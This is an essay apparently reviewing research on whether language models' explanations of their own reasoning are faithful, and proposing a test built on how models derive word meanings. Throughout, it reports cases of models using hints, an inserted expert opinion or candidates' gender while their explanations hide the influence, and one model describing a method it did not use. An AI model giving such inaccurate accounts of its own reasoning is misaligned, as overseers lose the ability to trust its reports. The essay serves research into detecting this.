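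Repeated and invented stories need different corrections. If a model repeats the preacher story, it has learned a false explanation that people really give, so better information about that word should help. A model that invents stories needs to answer "I don't know" more reliably when it lacks the information. *TruthfulQA* mainly tests for repeated falsehoods, which may be why its questions about word origins involve popular myths such as the police code behind "420".

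### Similar answers from different processes

When a model copies a folk etymology, its answer resembles a human one because people wrote it. The resemblance is therefore no evidence that the model analyses words as people do. A person who invented the story had to find the parts and connect them, but the model can repeat the story without doing either.

The false etymologies that models and people invent could reflect a deeper similarity between them, but equal scores would not establish it. GPT-5.4 recovered the source words of Korean coinages about as well as native speakers who hadn't studied linguistics, but the two could have made quite different mistakes. Comparing their wrong answers word by word would be more useful. If both derived 헬스닥 from "health" and "doctor", and made the same mistakes on many other words, that would be evidence that the same parts mislead them.

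Even this would not show how they arrived at the answers. Some apparent parallels between processing in people and in models are loose. For example, readers seem to activate "corn" briefly when they see "corner", and models combine tokens into whole words in their early layers. Both processes happen early and involve parts and whole words, but the reader finds a false part in a whole word, while the model reassembles a word that the tokenizer has split.

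## Whether word explanations are a good test of unfaithful explanation

A model that says Shell sort got its name "because it sorts in layers" is wrong about the name's history but makes no claim about itself. In the terms of *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), this is a failure of truthfulness (agreement with the facts), so even a large collection of false etymologies would not measure faithfulness. The formation scores in *KoAGE* are not evidence about faithfulness either.

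The objection is sound, but it rules out only one kind of question. Asking the model how it arrived at a meaning still tests faithfulness, because answers such as "I worked it out from the two words" and "I already knew the term" are claims about the model's own processing.

Some answers are hard to classify because the model may not be describing its own reasoning. Suppose a model writes that a lantern sort probably marks items one at a time, "since a lantern lights up what is near it". The "since" clause could be a report of how the model reached its guess, or it could be an argument for the guess, whose quality doesn't depend on how the model reached it. A test of faithfulness should therefore include a direct question about how the model reached its guess, and only explicit claims about that process should count.

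Nobody seems to have measured how reliable such claims are for words, but there is a good deal of evidence from other tasks.

### Influences that explanations leave out

In the best-known early work, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added text to questions to nudge models towards a particular answer. The models followed the nudge without mentioning it in their step-by-step reasoning. In another task, models had to choose between two people in a deliberately ambiguous situation. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence that made either choice slightly plausible, as Matton, Ness and colleagues explain in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). A model could then choose according to a stereotype but cite the evidence as its reason, and some did.

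In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported a similar failure in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The models often used a hint in the question without acknowledging it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from work on reasoning models in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although its answer used one. *Lie to Me* (2026) found the problem in several families of reasoning models, to very different degrees. Models acknowledged hints that relied on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules.

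Models' explanations can also leave out ordinary details of a question that influenced the answer, not just artificial hints. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

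To turn this into a score, Matton and colleagues changed or removed one detail of a question at a time. For each detail they measured how far the model's answers shifted (the causal effect, CE) and how often its explanations cited the detail as a reason (the explained effect, EE). Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the details in a question:

faithfulness = corr(CE, EE)

A score of 1 would mean explanations cite details in proportion to their real influence on the answers. On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The samples are too small to rank the models, since the plausible range for GPT-3.5's 0.75 runs from 0.42 to 1.00. Individual cases are more informative. In a question about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental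 state on arrival influenced Claude's answers most. Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but they always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used a larger set of 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question twice, once with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded a particular wrong option was correct. In three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the sentence raised the share of answers giving that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models followed the expert, only 0.5% to 3.1% of their explanations mentioned the expert.

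Those explanations stopped after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert's opinion more often. A bigger problem is that we can't tell from an omission what happened inside the model. Eftekharizadeh points out that the model may have built a justification from its answer alone, or may have used the expert's opinion while writing the explanation without mentioning it.

### Carrying the one

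A model can also describe a process that it doesn't seem to have used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum and the other computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

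This is closer to the case of words than the experiments with hints are, because the question contained nothing misleading. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. Something similar could happen with vocabulary. Dictionaries and books about language often explain a word's meaning from its parts, and a model could learn to explain any word this way, including one whose meaning it had simply stored.

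The addition result comes from one model and a few short prompts. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it can't fully rule out a carrying step. The researchers also found a case where the model's explanation was accurate. The model wrote that it had used the square root of 64 to work out the square root of 0.64, and its internal activity included that step.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

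Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests work only while models are easy to mislead. As models stop following hints, the tests will find fewer unfaithful explanations, even if the explanations have not improved. They propose instead to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with a similar question, as it should if it truly describes how the model decides.

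They showed a second model, the predictor, one answer from the model under study and asked it to guess the answer to a slightly different question. The predictor guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 84% with them, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover.

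So the explanations contained some information about how the models behave, though far from all of it. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to guess wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

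Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that outsiders lack.

That conclusion needs a stricter comparison, because a model is also more similar to itself than to models from other families. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made such a comparison with 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, they measured each model's preference both from the probabilities it assigned to the sentences and from its answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but their agreement beyond chance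 was weak (a kappa of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement).

If models could inspect their own knowledge, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near twin, a version trained from a different random start. But the answers predicted both sets of probabilities about equally well. The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found might also shrink if they compared near twins, although the tasks are quite different.

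Some experiments in which researchers controlled what the models had to report have given more encouraging results. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes one in which researchers trained two models to give specific weights to different attributes when making choices. The weights that the models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that their choices revealed. When the researchers then trained the models on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 in new subject areas.

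In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, directly for faithfulness. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and recorded whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. For example, adding "secretly" to "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" might change the model's answer about Jordan's motive. They rewarded the models for mentioning insertions that had changed the answer and for leaving out ones that had not. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66.

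In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models only to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at this, but their written explanations still didn't mention the insertions that mattered. A model may therefore be able to identify an influence when asked about it and still leave it out of its explanation.

### A test for words

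The same approach would work for word explanations. A researcher would ask a model what a term means, and then how it reached that meaning. Given what Cheah and colleagues found, it would make sense to ask the second question both as an open question and with choices such as "I knew the term" and "I inferred it from the words". People who hadn't seen the other results would then mark whether each reply cited the term's parts as the source of the meaning.

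The terms should include common and rare ones, transparent and opaque ones, and some that the researcher made up. The difficult step is finding out, without relying on the model's own explanation, whether its definition depended on the term's parts. There are at least three ways to do this.

A researcher could ask a model to define "lantern sort", then change the term to "anchor sort" and ask again. If the first definition describes a marker that lights up items and the second describes fixing items in place, the words "lantern" and "anchor" shaped the answers.

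Replacement works much less well on real terms, because it turns them into different terms. If a researcher changes "Shell sort" to "Husk sort", the model may stop describing the right method because it no longer recognises the name. A researcher who checks only whether the definition changes could wrongly conclude that the original depended on the meaning of "shell". It is safer to check how the definition changes. If the new definition involves peeling, the model is using the word's meaning, but if the output is "I don't know this method", the original name probably worked as a label.

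Activation patching, which earlier experiments used on idioms and drug names, changes the model's internal state without changing the words. A researcher could copy in the activations for "Shell" from a sentence where it is obviously a surname, then check whether the model still gives a definition about layers.

Eftekharizadeh's experiments show how easily such a result can mislead. Copying activations from a run that contained the expert's opinion shifted the measure of the explanation by 0.194. Copying them from a run in which the expert recommended a different option shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from the copying itself. In another test, editing a pattern that identified the recommended option almost perfectly had a clear effect on the explanation, but editing a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels had 61% to 76% as much effect.

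A patching test on words would need the same controls. Patching in activations for "Shell" as a surname would have to change the definition more than patching in activations from an unrelated word, and in the direction expected from the surname reading.

A researcher could also control where the meaning comes from by training a model on texts in which "lantern sort" means a method that repeatedly swaps the largest and smallest remaining items into place. Nobody could get this meaning from "lantern". If the model then outputs the taught definition with an explanation that it was worked out from the two words, the explanation is almost certainly false.

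This is the most convincing of the three methods because the researcher knows the cause in advance. It also guards against explanations that are right by luck. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to say so, without having examined its own structure. Similarly, a model that always answered "I already knew this term" would be right about most real terms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a report to be grounded, meaning it would change if what it describes changed. If the researcher chose at random which terms to teach, a model with grounded reports would report that it knew the taught terms and had inferred the others.

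Each method can fail in its own way, so a result would be much more persuasive if two of them agreed on it.

### Four outcomes and a worked example

Each term falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the explanation attributes the definition to the term's parts and whether the definition stays the same when the researcher removes their influence. Cheah and colleagues used the same scheme for inserted words. The table shows invented counts for a test with 200 terms.

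| | Definition changes without the parts' influence | Definition survives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation credits the parts | 45 (faithful) | 75 (unfaithful: credits an influence the answer didn't need) | 120 |
| Explanation doesn't credit the parts | 20 (unfaithful: omits a real influence) | 60 (faithful on this point) | 80 |
| Total | 65 | 135 | 200 |

By this measure, 75 of the 120 explanations that credit the parts (62.5%) are unfaithful. The measure does not depend on whether the definitions are correct.

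The figure of 62.5% means little without a comparison. The definition survived for 135 of all 200 terms, or 67.5%. So if the model had credited the parts for 120 terms picked at random, about 67.5% of those explanations would have been unfaithful. Its actual explanations were only slightly better than that. The correlation between crediting the parts and depending on them makes the same point:

φ = (45 × 60 − 75 × 20) / √(120 × 80 × 65 × 135) ≈ 0.13

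The correlation would be 1 for a perfectly faithful model and about 0 if the explanations were unrelated to the model's processing. It is also lowered by the 20 omissions, which are not counted in the figure of 62.5%.

The figure could also be too high. A definition may stay the same because the researcher failed to remove all of the parts' influence. Invented terms can help estimate how often this happens, since the model has no stored meaning for them and its definitions should nearly always change. If the method detected only 80% of the cases where a definition depends on the parts, the 45 detected cases would imply about 56 real ones, and the share of unfaithful explanations would fall to about 53%.

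Familiar transparent words cause a deeper problem, because a model may have stored the meaning of "bookshelf" and also be able to compose it from "book" and "shelf". If the researcher blocks one route, the other can still produce the right definition. The test would then count "I got it from 'book' and 'shelf'" as unfaithful, even though the parts may well have contributed to the original answer, which would make the explanation at least partly true. The four outcomes are clearest for terms with only one likely route, such as new compounds and terms with arbitrary taught meanings.

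A researcher could reduce this problem by measuring influence on a scale, as Matton and colleagues did, instead of checking only whether the definition stayed the same. If removing the parts made the correct definition of "bookshelf" 20% less likely, the parts had some influence, even if that definition was still the most likely one.

It would also help to compare the model's explanation with an outsider's guess. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier research showing that some methods for explaining a model produce the same output even after the model's weights are randomised, so that output can't be about the model. For words, the researcher could give a second model only the term and the definition and ask it to guess how the first model reached its answer. If the guesses matched the measurements as well as the first model's own account did, that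 account would contain no special information about its processing.

### The nearest experiments so far

No published study seems to have combined all these steps for compounds, idioms or technical terms. Mo and colleagues measured how the endings of invented drug names affected models' answers, but didn't ask the models how they had reached those answers. Kim and colleagues asked how speakers had formed Korean words, which is the historical question again.

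Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They taught a small model, Gemma 3 4B, new words that stood for kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. The training texts used each word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", followed by an answer of that kind, but never defined it. Training changed only the list of numbers that represents each new word.

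Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what each word meant and tested each description by using it in place of the word. An accurate description should have the same effect on the model's answers as the word. The table shows how far the word and the description each moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples, where 100% is a full match.

| Kind of answer | New word | Model's description of it | Best one-word synonym |
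|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven kinds tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the descriptions worked, although the model had never seen the words defined. But the word for answers full of "like" worked perfectly while its description largely failed, so a model can evidently use a word correctly without being able to define it.

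Plausibility is a poor guide to whether a word explanation is faithful. In one experiment, researchers trained a new word to produce single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, it suggested "lack". A human judge would probably have marked this as a false gloss, but asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" was therefore a fairly good description of the new word's effect.

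This experiment tested whether a model can describe how a word affects its behaviour, not whether it can explain how it arrived at the word's meaning. The new words also had no meaningful parts that the model could cite as the source of their meaning. Researchers could extend the method by training a model on new meanings for compounds of familiar words, such as "lantern sort", and then asking it where the meaning came from.

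The table below compares the proposed test with existing ones.

| Test | What researchers change | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Eftekharizadeh | An expert's opinion in the question | Whether the explanation mentions the expert |
| Matton and colleagues | One detail of the question at a time | How often explanations cite that detail |
| Mayne and colleagues | Up to two details of a realistic case | Whether the explanation helps predict the new answer |
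| Song and colleagues | Nothing; they measure sentence probabilities | The model's stated judgement of the sentences |
| Hewitt and colleagues | The meaning of a new word | Whether the model's description has the same effect |
| Proposed test | The influence or taught meaning of a term's parts | Whether the model says it used the parts |

The proposed test is most like that of Matton and colleagues, but it would use the parts of a term instead of the details of a question. It would also check the answer itself, since many terms have an agreed definition, whereas most of the ambiguous questions about social bias have no right answer beyond "undetermined". A version modelled on Mayne and colleagues would use fewer resources and need no access to the model's internals. A predictor would read the model's explanation of "lantern sort" and guess how the same model would define "anchor sort".

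### What words offer as a test

Test words are easy to obtain in large numbers, because any two nouns can be combined into a candidate term and people keep coining new terms. This partly answers the complaint that hint tests will stop working, since even a very capable model needs some source for the meaning of a new term. A model that reliably declines to define invented terms would give researchers less to measure, but they could still ask it for a guess labelled as one.

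Another advantage is that human ratings of transparency are available. The LADEC database, which Nagar and colleagues used, records both a compound's overall transparency and how much of its own meaning each part keeps. In "turtleneck", "neck" keeps more of its meaning than "turtle" does. A researcher could then check whether a model credits the part that influenced its answer or just the one that seems more relevant to people.

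A model could also seem to explain itself faithfully just by judging how transparent each word is. It could say that it used the parts of transparent words and already knew opaque ones, which would often be true even if the model were describing the words and not its own processing. Researchers could use the ratings to check for this by comparing its accounts of equally transparent terms that it had and hadn't learned. If the accounts varied with transparency but not with learning, they would not be reports of what the model had done.

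People can take much of the same test, since researchers can also teach them arbitrary meanings or replace part of a term. Their explanations would be useful for comparison but not as a gold standard, because Keysar and Bly's idiom experiments suggest that people also misjudge where a meaning came from.

With real words, unlike invented ones, a model may have memorized the etymology along with the definition. Asked how it reached the meaning of "hamburger", it might recite the derivation from Hamburg, which is true but doesn't answer the question. A careless grader could mistake this for a claim that the model used the word's parts. The model is therefore most likely to recite a memorized etymology for the most familiar words, whose definitions are the easiest to check.

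Another difficulty is that retrieval and composition are rarely separate. Oh and colleagues found that models carry an idiom's figurative and literal readings forward together, so "Did you remember it or work it out?" may have no simple answer. "A bit of both" might be the most faithful reply, and the marking scheme would have to allow for it.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a more general doubt about tests of this kind, which assume that a model behaves consistently. The same model can give different answers and explanations when a question is repeated, so a definition might change after a replacement just by chance. Repeating each question helps, and Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses per question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that randomness explained less than half of the shortfall in their scores for two models. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, while a predictor that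 always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%.

Patching a model requires its weights, as does teaching it words the way Hewitt and colleagues did, but companies keep the weights of many of the strongest systems private. Replacement only requires asking the model questions, so researchers could at least use it on any model. Eftekharizadeh, Hewitt and colleagues, and Cheah and colleagues all edited or trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to larger ones. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that during training, faithful explanations of decisions appeared suddenly, long after the decisions themselves became good. A small model's failure to explain its definitions would therefore be weak evidence about a larger or better-trained one.

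It is also unclear how far results about words would apply to other explanations. Cheah and colleagues found that training on one kind of inserted text carried over only weakly to another kind. After training on random words, Llama improved somewhat on phrases expressing a user's opinion, but training on those phrases did not improve its results on random words. Qwen showed no such transfer in either direction. A model might also have more reason to hide a bias in hiring than a guess about what "lantern sort" means, so good results on words would not show that its explanations of hiring decisions were faithful.

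The test would be most useful for the narrower question of whether a model can tell a meaning it has learned from one it has just made up. The taught-meaning version could answer this with fairly little ambiguity. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training can teach models to describe their internal workings faithfully. Terms with known, randomly assigned sources would be good material for that training, as long as researchers held out other terms to check that the model had learned to report the source and not just repeat the labels.
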